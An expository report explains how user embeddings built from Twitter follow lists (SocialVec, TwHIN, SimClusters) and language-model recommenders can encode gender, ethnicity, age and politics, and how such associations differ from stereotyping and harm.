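# Social biases and stereotypes in user representations built from follow networks and in recommendations by large language models

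## User representations, recommendations and stereotypes: the basic ideas

A recommender system is a program that selects or orders items for a person, such as songs, films, news outlets or accounts to follow. Some recommenders have little information about a person beyond the accounts they follow on a social platform. Those accounts are useful evidence of the person's taste, but also of their gender, age, ethnicity, education and politics, since people who differ in those respects tend to follow different accounts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also recommend items from a written list of a person's likes. Both kinds of system raise the worry that people will receive recommendations based on stereotypes about their group.

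Suppose a system knows only that a user follows Adam Schefter, an American sports reporter, and Chick-fil-A, a fast-food chain. It now has to rank twenty musicians for this user, then twenty news outlets, then a list of politicians. It must decide, for example, whether to put Kendrick Lamar above Taylor Swift, Fox News above The New York Times, and Ron DeSantis above Bernie Sanders. Many Americans would readily guess, based on the assumption that the user is probably a man and probably a conservative. *Social Knowledge for Cross-Domain User Preference Modeling* (Lotan, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind, built from the follow lists of thousands of users of Twitter (now X), with far more than two accounts per user.

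### From two accounts to a ranking

A Twitter user can follow Schefter without Schefter following back. Lotan and Minkov (2023), in *Social world knowledge*, therefore describe the follow network as a directed graph, in which each account is a point and an arrow runs from the follower to the account followed. A user who follows two accounts co-follows them, and everything else here is based on co-following.

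A program can turn these arrows into vectors, which are lists of numbers that can be pictured as positions on a map. The program gives every popular account a vector and adjusts the numbers until accounts with many followers in common lie close together. It can then place a user on the same map by averaging the vectors of the accounts the user follows. This average is called a user embedding.

With only two numbers per vector the arithmetic fits on a napkin. Put the sports reporter at (4, 1) and the restaurant chain at (2, 3). The user, as their average, sits at (3, 2). To rank singers, the program measures how nearly each singer's arrow points the same way as the user's. This measure is cosine similarity:

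cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Singers at (3, 3), (1, 4) and (−2, 3) score 0.98, 0.74 and 0 with this user, so they are ranked in that order. Real embeddings have many more numbers per vector, and none of the numbers is labelled as standing for gender, political party or anything else.

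The method can work for a user who has expressed no view on music, to the extent that tastes in different domains go together. Lotan and colleagues suggest that they do because preferences vary with age, gender and education, so someone who likes action films may be more likely to favour sports cars. The demographic signal is thus part of what makes the method useful, and removing it could make the recommendations less accurate.

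A language model can make recommendations without being given any vectors. Lotan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the names of some accounts that a person follows and a list of candidates, and asked it to rank the candidates for that person. The model had presumably learned which names belong together from its training text. A written request can also contain implicit cues, which are details such as a name, a dialect or a passing mention of a hobby from which a model may guess an attribute that the user never stated.

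### Homophily, proxies and the two sides of bias

Homophily is the sociological term for people's tendency to connect with others who resemble them. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a feather*, document it in marriage, friendship, work and advice relationships. They find the strongest divides along race and ethnicity, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. People who resemble each other also end up with similar follow lists, partly because they share tastes and partly because they hear about things from one another. These lists can include accounts such as restaurant chains, which have no age or religion, so following them is not itself homophily. As a result, a follow network contains a lot of information about users' backgrounds even if it doesn't record them explicitly.

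A sensitive attribute is a trait on which unequal treatment is a concern. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists gender, age, nationality, religion, occupation and race; for this report, political opinion is also a sensitive attribute. A proxy is a permitted signal that carries information about such an attribute. Deleting a "gender" field from a database achieves little because proxies for gender, such as following a particular sports reporter, remain in the data.

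User-side bias is unequal treatment of the people who receive recommendations, for instance if a system ranks news outlets well for men and badly for women. Author-side bias is unequal treatment of the people whose accounts or posts could be recommended, for instance if female journalists reach fewer readers than equally relevant male journalists. A system can have either bias or both. Ma and colleagues use the broader term "item-side" fairness, which also covers products and films. They found hardly any work that dealt mainly with social bias on the item side, which they attribute to researchers rarely having data on the sensitive attributes of the people behind the items.

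### Association, prediction, stereotyping, harm

Discussions of bias in these systems often conflate four different claims, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others.

An encoded association is a statistical link between a sensitive attribute and users' positions in an embedding. Even a small average difference between the vectors of male and female users is such an association. The standard test is a probe, a simple model that researchers train to predict the attribute from the vector. If the probe beats chance on users it was not trained on, the vectors contain information about the attribute, but the result does not show whether or how a recommender uses that information.

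An accurate prediction about a group is a true statement about rates. In Lotan and Minkov's sample of Twitter users, whom crowd workers had labelled by political leaning, 24% were Republican. Their figures imply that the share was about 53% among those who followed Chick-fil-A. Predicting that roughly half of the chain's followers in that sample were Republican would be accurate and would not insult anyone.

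Stereotyping means applying a generalisation about a group to a person because of their real or presumed membership, in place of evidence about that person. A system is stereotyping if it moves Ron DeSantis to the top because it takes our user for a Republican, and it would get the party wrong almost half the time for followers like those in the sample. This definition does not settle whether stereotyping is wrong. The philosopher Erin Beeghly defends a similarly broad usage in *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2025). Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, reports that Beeghly holds that to stereotype an individual is to "judge that person by group membership", and that she rejects accounts that make stereotypes bad by definition.

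The phrase "in place of evidence about that person" is hard to apply here, because following Chick-fil-A is evidence about the person. If a program recommends a country singer because people who follow the chain also tend to follow that singer, the recommendation is not obviously based on the user's group. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty with chatbots, where there is no sharp line between wanted personalisation and stereotyping. They also point out that a cue such as playing basketball can mislead, because anyone can play.

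Two checks help, though neither settles every case. The first is to add individual evidence that goes against the group pattern. If our user also follows Bernie Sanders and three union organisers, the ranking of politicians should change a lot. If it doesn't, the ranking is based on something other than the person. The second is a counterfactual test, which compares the recommendations a system gives when only the user's stated or implied attribute changes. This is easy with a written request, where a tester can swap one word, but harder with a follow list, where the attribute is only implied by the pattern of accounts. Ma and colleagues caution that different recommendations are not necessarily unfair, because groups may really differ in what they want.

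A harm is a loss to somebody, such as a reader who never sees an outlet they would have valued or a musician whose account gains fewer followers. Harm can occur without stereotyping, as when a system has so little data on a small group that it serves them poorly. A stereotyped guess about a singer, meanwhile, may do no more than make the user skip a song. Beeghly would resist separating stereotyping from harm so sharply, since on her view stereotyping can itself constitute wrongful discrimination as well as cause it. If that is right, a tally of losses will miss some of the wrongs. Her theory allows for many kinds of wrong and for benefits that outweigh them, and Puddifoot doubts that it gives people who disagree about a particular case a way to resolve it. For measurement, it is sensible to record stereotyping and loss separately and let readers weigh them.

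### Stereotypes as exaggerated differences

So far "stereotype" has meant a way of treating people. There is also a question about the beliefs involved: why do generalisations about groups so often go wrong in the same direction? Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, give an answer precise enough to compute with. They build on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who called an attribute "representative" of a class if it is much more frequent there than in a relevant comparison class. For a trait t, a group G and a comparison group −G, representativeness is the likelihood ratio

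R = P(t | G) / P(t | −G)

where P(t | G) is the share of group G that has the trait. Representative traits come to mind first, so people give them too much weight. A stereotype, in this model, is the distorted picture of the group that results.

Bordalo and colleagues' leading example is the belief that Floridians are old. They give the 2010 census figures in a draft of the paper. The last column divides one share by the other.

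| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 |

The two populations are nearly the same. People over 65 are the smallest of the four age groups in Florida, but they distinguish it most. One version of the model multiplies each true share by its ratio raised to a power θ, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The belief is accurate when θ is 0. When θ is 1, the imagined share of over-65s rises from 17% to 23%, and when θ is 3 it reaches 36%, which makes them the largest group in the imagined population.

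Under this definition, stereotypes exaggerate real differences, so they contain what psychologists call a kernel of truth. They also depend on the comparison, so a group can acquire a new stereotype without changing, because people have begun to compare it with a different group. Stereotypes mislead most when groups are alike. For example, only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but the Irish are stereotyped as red-haired because their hair colour differs from that of other populations mainly in this rare type. The stereotype that Swedes are blond is fairly accurate, since most Swedes are.

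Bordalo and colleagues contrast their model with an older one in economics, statistical discrimination, in which people judge an individual by the true distribution of traits in the group. Such judgments can be unfair to the individual, but they don't exaggerate the group's traits. Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, traces the error to language. "Floridians are old" can mean that most Floridians are old, which is false, or that more of them are old than of other people, which is true. A listener can easily mistake the true claim for the false one.

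### Why the definition fits systems that learn from co-following

Bordalo and colleagues were writing about human memory. Their ratio nevertheless turns up, almost unchanged, in the mathematics of embeddings. To find the accounts most characteristic of each group, Lotan and Minkov used a standard measure of association, pointwise mutual information (PMI). For an account e and a group c it is

PMI(e, c) = log [ P(e, c) / (P(e) P(c)) ] = log [ P(e | c) / P(e) ]

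The right-hand form is the logarithm of a representativeness ratio, with the whole population as the comparison group. Chick-fil-A had the highest score for Republicans, 1.15, and Schefter scored 1.02 for men. These must be base-2 logarithms, because natural ones would put the male share of Schefter's followers above 100%. A score of 1.15 then means that Chick-fil-A's followers were about 2.2 times as likely to be Republican as the sample at large, and 2.2 times 24% gives the 53% above. For Schefter, in a sample that was 44% male, the same calculation gives about 89%. Chick-fil-A therefore has the higher score, even though a guess that one of its followers is Republican is much less reliable than a guess that one of Schefter's is a man. The scores also don't measure how common it is for members of the group to follow the account; an account that only a few Republicans follow can still be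 their most distinctive one.

The embedding also gives much more weight to what sets a group apart than to what its members share with everyone else. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, analysed the training method that Lotan and Minkov later adapted from words to accounts. They proved that, given enough dimensions, it makes the product of an item's vector and a context's vector equal to the PMI of the pair, minus a constant. In a follow network, this means that training fits the vectors to how much more often than chance the same people follow two accounts.

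The parallel with human stereotyping has limits. Real embeddings have too few dimensions to satisfy the equation exactly, and a cosine ranking compares accounts' vectors with each other, which is not the product that Levy and Goldberg analysed. In people, the exaggeration happens in recall. An embedding has no beliefs to distort, so exaggeration can enter only when a program, or a person reading its output, treats "distinctive of this group" as though it meant "likely for this person". What counts as distinctive also depends on the comparison group, which for Lotan and Minkov's vectors is a training sample of users in the United States who posted in English. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) already applies the same likelihood ratio to what language models predict about American political parties.

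In the ethical statement of their 2026 paper, Lotan and colleagues write that social user representations "might encode social biases and stereotypes", and they call for research on understanding and reducing such biases. These claims need different evidence. A probe can show that the vectors encode an association with gender or party. Showing a stereotype would require finding rankings that exaggerate the real difference between groups, or that follow the group pattern even when the user's own follows point elsewhere. Whether anyone is worse off is a separate question. For the person who follows a sports reporter and a chicken restaurant, the questions are why DeSantis is at the top of the list and what harm a wrong guess would do.

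## How a list of followed accounts is turned into a vector

The napkin example used made-up positions for the sports reporter and the restaurant chain. To find real ones, a program has to process many follow lists. The clearest public example is a method called SocialVec, which Lotan and Minkov first described in a 2021 preprint, *SocialVec*, and explained more fully in a 2023 article.

### Choosing the users and the accounts

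Lotan and Minkov started with tweets from 2015 by more than 10 million people. They randomly sampled 1.3 million users in the United States who had posted in English, and early in 2020 they downloaded the full list of accounts that each one followed. The lists contained 1.236 billion follow links to 90.4 million different accounts. The sampled users had all joined Twitter by 2015, so the sample must include very few people who were teenagers in 2020, which matters for any study of age that uses the vectors.

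Most of the 90.4 million accounts have only a handful of followers in the sample, too few for a program to learn much about them. Lotan and Minkov therefore kept only the 201,247 accounts with at least 350 followers there, or about 0.03% of the sampled users. They call these accounts entities. Many are not famous in the usual sense. Only about 16% have a matching entry in Wikipedia or its sister database Wikidata, and the figure is 5% among the 10,000 least popular entities. Those without an entry include accounts devoted to hobbies and professional topics.

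The median user followed 526 accounts, of which 108 were entities. The averages are much higher, at 978 and 228, because some people follow thousands of accounts. Roughly four fifths of a typical follow list therefore drops out before training, including most of the user's friends, relatives and colleagues. SocialVec loses nearly all of the personal ties in which homophily operates. Any information about gender or ethnicity in its vectors has to come from which singers, shops, politicians and other public accounts people choose to follow.

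### Training on pairs of accounts

SocialVec adapts Word2Vec, a method that learns vectors for words by predicting which words appear near each other in text. Lotan and Minkov treat each follow list as a sentence in which word order doesn't matter. The program takes each entity on the list in turn and tries to predict every other entity on the same list. Training looks for the vectors that minimise this loss function:

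L = − Σ_{u ∈ U} Σ_{i, j ∈ E_u, i ≠ j} log P(j | i)

Here U is the set of users, E_u is the set of entities that user u follows, and P(j | i) is the probability that the program assigns to entity j given entity i. The loss is large when the program assigns low probabilities to pairs that occur in the data.

Every entity has two vectors: t for when the program predicts from it, and c for when the program has to predict it. The textbook formula for the probability is

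P(j | i) = exp(t_i · c_j) / Σ_k exp(t_i · c_k)

The bottom line adds up 201,247 terms, and the mean and standard deviation that Lotan and Minkov report imply something like 200 billion pairs to train on. Nobody wants to compute that sum 200 billion times. Skip-gram with negative sampling, the version of Word2Vec that they used, replaces the prediction with an easier task, which is to tell a real pair from a fake one. For each real pair, the program draws 20 other entities at random, with popular ones more likely to come up, and replaces log P(j | i) with

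log σ(t_i · c_j) + Σ_{k=1}^{20} log σ(−t_i · c_k), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the program can treat the result as the probability that a pair is real. The first term rewards a high product for the real pair, and the other 20 terms reward low products for the fake pairs.

Suppose a user follows both Chick-fil-A and the country singer Carrie Underwood. Early in training, the dot product of their vectors is near 0, so σ, the estimated probability that the pair is real, is about 0.5. With an initial learning rate of 0.03, the program moves Chick-fil-A's vector towards Underwood's by adding 0.03 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.015 of Underwood's vector. It moves Chick-fil-A's vector away from those of the 20 random entities in the same way. Once the product reaches 3, σ is 0.95 and the pull towards Underwood's vector is about a tenth as strong.

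Because the program learns from pairs, people with long lists influence the result disproportionately. A user with 228 entities supplies 51,756 ordered pairs, about four and a half times as many as the median user with 108. According to the preprint, Lotan and Minkov dropped users who follow more than 1,000 accounts, assuming that such people are not selective, and this partly reduces the imbalance.

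Each vector has 100 numbers. Training never uses anyone's gender, party or age, but Lotan and Minkov chose the vector size, and in the preprint the other settings as well, partly by checking how well the vectors predicted users' personal traits. A system tuned only to recommend music might have different settings.

In the resulting vectors, entities that appeal to similar audiences are close together. The five closest to Hillary Clinton all appeal to Democrats: Elizabeth Warren, Michelle Obama, Planned Parenthood, the CNN journalist Jim Acosta and Cory Booker. For comparison, Lotan and Minkov looked up Clinton in vectors trained on Wikipedia's text and links. Her nearest neighbours there include Donald Trump. This makes sense for an encyclopaedia, since the two ran against each other, but it doesn't help predict what her followers like.

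Averaging the vectors of followed accounts places any user with a follow list in the same vector space without further training, even if the user was not in the training sample. It also gives every follow the same weight, whether the user reads the account daily, forgot about it years ago or follows it to argue with it.

### Why the products approach pointwise mutual information

Levy and Goldberg's proof linking this kind of training to pointwise mutual information (PMI) relies on a balance between the pulls and the pushes. Suppose entities i and j form a real pair n_ij times in the training data. Let n_i be the number of real pairs with i in the first position, n_j the number with j in the second, and D the total number of real pairs. If the program draws k random entities for each real pair, it will generate i and j as a fake pair about k n_i n_j / D times.

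Write x for the product t_i · c_j. Each real meeting pulls x up with strength 1 − σ(x), and each fake meeting pushes it down with strength σ(x). The two forces cancel when

n_ij (1 − σ(x)) = k (n_i n_j / D) σ(x)

Since σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) equals e^x, this gives

x = log [ n_ij D / (n_i n_j) ] − log k = PMI(i, j) − log k

With k = 20, log k is about 3.0 in natural logarithms. Training therefore steers two entities that share only as many followers as chance predicts towards a product of −3.0, and a pair that turns up twice as often as chance towards −2.3. The constant is the same for every pair, so the differences between pairs come from PMI. (Word2Vec programs usually flatten the popularity of the entities they draw at random, which adds a further term that depends on how popular j is.)

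The PMI values for all pairs of entities would fill a table of about 40 billion cells, with a row and a column for each entity. Training approximates this table, minus the constant, with products of row vectors and column vectors, which is called matrix factorisation. The vectors contain only about 40 million numbers, roughly one for every thousand cells, so the program reduces its loss most by using its 100 dimensions for patterns that affect a great many cells at once. A division that affects who follows tens of thousands of accounts, such as gender, age, ethnicity or politics, is therefore probably a better use of a dimension than a quirk that links two obscure podcasts.

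### A population in which only gender matters

An invented population of 500 men and 500 women shows how vectors built from follows can encode gender even when nobody intended them to. Account A has 36% of the men and 4% of the women as followers, and account B has 18% of the men and 2% of the women. Within each gender, people who follow A are no more or less likely than others to follow B.

| | 500 men | 500 women | All 1,000 |
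|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Follow B | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Follow both | 32.4 | 0.4 | 32.8 |
| Follow both, as chance predicts | 32.4 | 0.4 | 20 |

Among the men, the number who follow both accounts is exactly what would be expected by chance, and the same is true among the women. In the combined population, the number expected by chance is 200 × 100 / 1,000 = 20, but the actual number is 32.8. The ratio is 1.64, so the PMI in base 2 is 0.71. Training will move the vectors for A and B closer together, although their only connection is that both accounts have mostly male followers.

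The ratio follows a simple rule. For two groups of equal size, let d be the male share of an account's followers minus the female share. A's followers are 90% male and 10% female, so d is 0.8, and B's d is also 0.8. If gender is the only link between two accounts, then

observed co-followers / chance co-followers = 1 + d_A d_B

which here is 1 + 0.64. Add an account C that attracts 36% of the women and 4% of the men. Its d is −0.8, the ratio for A and C is 0.36, the PMI is −1.47, and training pushes the two apart. Mild differences have little effect on any one pair: two accounts with 60% male followers have a ratio of only 1.04. But the rule applies to every pair in the table, and it needs just one number per account. A single direction on the map can therefore hold nearly everything that gender contributes to 40 billion cells, which makes gender very cheap to encode.

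In real data, A and B might also appeal to the same men because they are about the same sport. PMI does not separate this cause from the effect of gender. An all-male population of 1,000 in which people who like A also tend to like B could produce the same counts of 200, 100 and 32.8, and a program given only those counts could not distinguish the two populations. In the invented population, a woman who follows A has a 2% chance of following B, the same as any other woman, but B would look like a sensible recommendation for her because 16.4% of A's followers also follow B, compared with 10% of people in general.

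Averaging probably strengthens the effect. Suppose each account's vector combines a lean towards one gender with a part specific to that account, and that these specific parts are unrelated to each other. Averaging over 100 accounts shrinks the specific parts to about a tenth of their original size, while a lean that most of the accounts share stays as large as it was. A user's vector therefore reveals more about the broad traits behind the follow list than about any single interest on it. Simple classifiers can indeed predict several personal traits from these averages.

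### TwHIN and ideology scaling

Twitter's own engineers built their vectors differently. El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues (2022), in *TwHIN*, describe an embedding that Twitter used in its live products, trained on more than a billion nodes and 100 billion links. The nodes include users, tweets, advertisers and advertisements, and the links include following, liking, replying and clicking. Every node has a vector, and so does every type of link. The score for a possible link is

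f(s, r, t) = (θ_s + θ_r) · θ_t

where s is the source, r the relation and t the target. Say a user sits at (1, 2) and another account at (2, 1). If the vector for "follows" is (1, 0), the score for the user following the account is (2, 2) · (2, 1) = 6. If the vector for "retweets" is (0, −1), the score for the user retweeting a post at the same position is (1, 1) · (2, 1) = 3. The same two positions thus give different predictions for different actions.

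TwHIN also learns to distinguish real links from fake ones, which the program makes by replacing one end of a real link with a random node of the same type. It is designed to predict what a user will do next on the platform, whereas SocialVec aims to capture the social meaning of public accounts. TwHIN keeps ordinary users as nodes, so a link between two friends directly pulls their vectors together. Homophily in the strict sense can therefore affect TwHIN's vectors in a way that SocialVec mostly prevents. Shared audiences can still affect the vectors too. If A and B have mostly male followers, the program can predict follow links better by placing men nearer to both.

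El-Kishky and colleagues trained separate embeddings for following and for engagement with tweets, because they expected two such dense kinds of link to interfere with each other. They tested both in Twitter's search engine, where the baseline scored 55.7 on a standard measure of how well a system ranks results. Adding the follow-based user vector raised the score to 56.2, adding the engagement-based one raised it to 56.6, and adding both also gave 56.6. In this one task, the follow-based vector made no measurable difference when the engagement-based vector was already included.

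They also tested whether one vector is enough to represent a user. For suggesting accounts to follow, they compared a single vector with a mixture of several, each representing a cluster of interests. The top ten suggestions included 0.58% of the target accounts with the single vector and 3.70% with the mixture. Their single vectors were trained individually, not averaged like SocialVec's, but the same problem should affect an average. The average for someone who follows both opera houses and monster-truck drivers lies somewhere between the two, perhaps close to accounts that interest neither audience.

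Political scientists had a narrower aim when they began to use follow lists. Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, estimates where users and politicians stand on a line from left to right. The probability that user i follows political account j is

P(i follows j) = σ( α_j + β_i − γ (θ_i − φ_j)² )

In this model, θ_i is the user's position and φ_j is the politician's. α_j accounts for famous politicians having more followers of every kind, β_i accounts for some users being more interested in politics, and γ sets how quickly the probability of a follow falls with distance. With α and β at 0 and γ at 1, a user at +1 has a 49% chance of following a politician at +1.2 and a 2% chance of following one at −1.

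The line runs from left to right because Barberá gives the model only political accounts. If singers and sports reporters were included, the best single line might instead reflect age or ethnicity. Ideology scaling is meant to measure a sensitive attribute, and a researcher can read it off directly and compare it with other evidence, such as how politicians vote. SocialVec contains similar political information, but it is spread across 100 unlabelled numbers along with everything else that divides audiences. This makes SocialVec more useful for ranking singers, but it also lets a system use somebody's politics without anyone having decided that it should.

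### What X's recommender uses now

X has since rebuilt its recommender. Its owner, Elon Musk, says the feed has been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. X has published code several times in 2026, and in the notes for the May version, X (2026) says the system has dropped "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

When a user opens the "For You" feed on X, two components fetch posts. Thunder collects recent posts from accounts that the user follows, and Phoenix searches posts from everybody else. Phoenix turns the user's features and history of likes, replies and shares into one vector and each post into another, then retrieves the posts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the user's. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or report each post,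 and X combines these probabilities into a score. The transformer's architecture comes from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's company xAI, but X trains it to predict behaviour on the platform, which is different from asking a chatbot to choose posts.

X still represents a user as a vector and compares vectors by their product, as Twitter did in 2022. The main change is in the data used to build the vectors. X says that the model learns relevance from sequences of engagement. It also lists the accounts a user follows among the user features that the system loads, so follows may contribute directly to the vector, but they are no longer its main input.

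Follow lists matter more outside the vector, because they determine everything that Thunder fetches and also affect the final order of posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the configuration X released in August multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. Such a post needs a predicted score a third higher to match one from a followed account. The same configuration gives the probability that the user will follow the author a weight of 4, against 0.5 for a like, so posts that are likely to lengthen the follow list rank higher. *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July X also began to favour posts from people who follow the user back, which brings ordinary social ties, and the homophily in them, back into the ranking.

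The August code may still use vectors built from follows in one place. Antipov reports that it includes SimClusters, which works alongside Phoenix to find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. SimClusters is older than the Grok-based system. When Satuluri and colleagues at Twitter described it in the 2020 paper *SimClusters*, it linked popular accounts that had many followers in common, sorted them into about 145,000 communities, and represented each user by the communities of the accounts they followed. Like SocialVec, it relied on co-following, but it used these communities instead of SocialVec's 100 dimensions.

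If X still builds SimClusters in this way, it still uses follow-based vectors to select some of the posts its users see. One hint that it does is that about 24% of the August code is in Scala, according to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, whereas the May code was entirely in Rust and Python. Scala was the main language of Twitter's older recommender, so X seems to have carried over old components, though these could equally be its content filters or SimClusters. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes meant to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies.

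The move from follows to engagement gives no reason to think that the vectors no longer encode gender or politics. If "follows A" is replaced with "likes A's posts" in the invented population, the arithmetic is the same, with 32.8 people where 20 would be expected by chance. Outsiders can't easily measure how strong these associations are at X. The older code contained explicit references to Musk's posts and to the two American parties. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, calls the Grok-based version "less transparent than one might initially assume". Any such preference would now be in the numbers the transformer has learned. X has released a small pretrained model and synthetic data for experiments. Outsiders can use these to rerun the procedure but not to probe the vectors of real users,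 as Lotan and Minkov could do with theirs.

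## What the vectors reveal about gender, age, ethnicity and politics

Anyone can download SocialVec's vectors and test what they reveal about users from the accounts they follow. Lotan and Minkov were the first to do this, using 3,558 Twitter users whom crowd workers had labelled for gender, ethnicity, age, education, income, politics and whether they had children. They trained a separate probe for each trait on the users' embeddings.

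### How to read a probe's score

The probe was logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics. It multiplies each of the 100 numbers in a user's vector u by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(trait | u) = σ(w · u + b)

Lotan and Minkov fitted the weights w and the constant b on 80% of the labelled users and tested the probe on the other 20%. Since w is also a list of 100 numbers, it defines a direction on the map. The further a user lies in that direction, the higher the probability. They also tried networks with several layers, but the simple probe worked best, so a single direction per trait was enough.

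They report the results as AUC ("area under the curve") scores. An AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it. Suppose a probe gives three Republicans probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 of being Republican, and gives two Democrats 0.5 and 0.1. The Republican has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs of a Republican and a Democrat, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

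The percentage of correct guesses would be misleading here because 82% of users in this dataset had no children. A program that always answers "no children" is right that often without having learned anything, but its AUC is only 0.5.

| Trait | Larger category | SocialVec | Wikidata | Wikipedia | Tweet text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | White, 57% | 0.953 | 0.864 | 0.704 | 0.785 |
| Gender | Female, 56% | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.641 | 0.768 |
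| Politics | Democrat, 76% | 0.798 | 0.694 | 0.599 | 0.654 |
| Education | High school, 67% | 0.739 | 0.690 | 0.628 | 0.740 |
| Age | 25 or under, 56% | 0.738 | 0.686 | 0.614 | 0.695 |
| Income | $35,000 or less, 64% | 0.732 | 0.682 | 0.635 | 0.748 |
| Children | None, 82% | 0.683 | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.575 |

The SocialVec probe ranks a pair of users correctly about 19 times in 20 when one is Black and the other white, but just over two-thirds of the time when one is a parent and the other is not. The test sets are small, so the third decimal place of these scores means little. Only 1,790 users had a political label, so the test set for politics held about 358 people, about 86 of them Republicans. For a test set of that size and makeup, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.06 either way.

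### Follows compared with facts and tweets

The Wikidata and Wikipedia columns also use follow lists. They differ only in the vectors that Lotan and Minkov averaged, which were built from a database of facts or an encyclopaedia instead of from co-following. Even the Wikidata version reaches 0.864 for ethnicity. The names on a follow list are therefore revealing even without co-following data, as long as the vectors describe those people reasonably well.

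SocialVec covers far more accounts than the other sources, which gives it an unfair advantage in this comparison. The median user had 104 accounts with a SocialVec vector, 27 with a Wikipedia one and 19 with a Wikidata one. Lotan and Minkov therefore ran SocialVec again using only accounts that the other sources also covered, which left a median of 25 per user. The probe still scored 0.924 for ethnicity, 0.859 for gender and 0.748 for politics, only slightly below its scores with the full lists, even though the typical list had shrunk by three quarters. Most of SocialVec's lead thus comes from what co-following adds about each account.

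For the tweet-text column, Lotan and Minkov collected up to 200 recent tweets per user, turned each tweet into a vector with FastText, a standard language tool, and averaged each user's vectors. Follows predicted ethnicity, gender and politics much better than tweets did. Tweets predicted income slightly better, and the two predicted education equally well, perhaps because schooling and income affect how people write.

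I would not conclude from this that follow lists reveal more than writing does, because averaging tweet vectors is a crude way to read someone's tweets. Svitlana Volkova and colleagues, who compiled the original dataset, had earlier used counts of words and phrases in the tweets and scored 0.93 for ethnicity and 0.90 for gender, about the same as SocialVec. That comparison isn't fair either, because they had more labelled users to learn from and an earlier set of tweets.

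SocialVec gets its scores without the user's friends and relatives, whose accounts are too small to have vectors, and including them might reveal more. Ye (2019), in *The Secret Lives of Names?*, trained vectors for people's names on Twitter, based on which names appear in the same list. When the lists contained everyone that a user followed, on average 68% of a surname's nearest neighbours belonged to the same ethnic group, against 25% for randomly placed names. After Ye removed accounts with more than 10,000 followers, the figure rose to 72%. The share of same-gender neighbours rose from 50% to 65% for men's first names but fell from 91% to 88% for women's. Ye argues that people resemble their friends and family more than they resemble the celebrities they follow. This makes SocialVec's 0.953 for ethnicity more surprising, since it leaves out friends and family.

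### Whether the labels were right

The labels were guesses by crowd workers, who read each user's self-description, profile data and past tweets and then chose between two categories for each trait. Nobody asked the users themselves, so an AUC of 0.953 shows only that the probe's predictions closely match the workers' guesses, which may reflect the workers' own stereotypes.

If a worker assumes that anyone who quotes rap lyrics is Black, they will mislabel a white user who quotes them. That user probably follows rappers too. The probe learns to associate following rappers with the label "Black", and when it repeats the worker's mistake, its prediction is counted as correct. Education and income labels are even more vulnerable to this problem, because tweets rarely mention salary and workers have to infer it from other cues.

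Random mistakes would instead lower the scores. If workers choose the wrong one of two roughly equal categories at random in a share e of cases, even a perfect probe can score only about 1 − e. With a score of 0.953, at most about 5% of the labels can be random mistakes. So either the workers were right about ethnicity at least about 95% of the time, or many of their mistakes followed the same pattern as the follow lists. The first is plausible, since many profiles have photographs, but distinguishing the two would require the users' own answers about their ethnicity.

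The choice of users also makes the task easier. The dataset has only two ethnic categories, white and African American, and about 580 of the 3,485 users labelled for age have no ethnic label. Presumably many of them were Hispanic or Asian, or were people whose ethnicity the workers could not determine. Nearly half have no political label. The 0.798 score applies to people whose politics a stranger could work out from their profile and tweets, and it would probably be lower for everyone else.

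The score for age may be too low. Lotan and Minkov downloaded the follow lists in October 2020, several years after the workers labelled the users, so some users labelled "25 or under" were no longer that young.

### News outlets between Obama and Trump

Politics can be tested without crowd workers. Lotan and Minkov took the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama and Donald Trump as two poles, and scored every news outlet n by its closeness to each:

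PO(n) = cos(n, Trump) − cos(n, Obama)

An outlet with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to Trump and 0.2 to Obama scores +0.3, which puts it on the Republican side. Lotan and Minkov compared their ranking with two Pew Research Center surveys from 2014 and 2019. Pew had recruited a random sample of American adults by home address, asked them about their party and views, and ranked outlets by the politics of their audiences.

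Spearman's correlation measured how well the rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. SocialVec scored 0.82 against the first survey and 0.85 against the second. It also put 94% and 97% of the outlets on the correct side of the centre, and the ones it misplaced had the fewest followers in the Twitter sample. Vectors trained on Wikipedia scored only 0.36 and 0.28, and those from Wikidata scored below zero.

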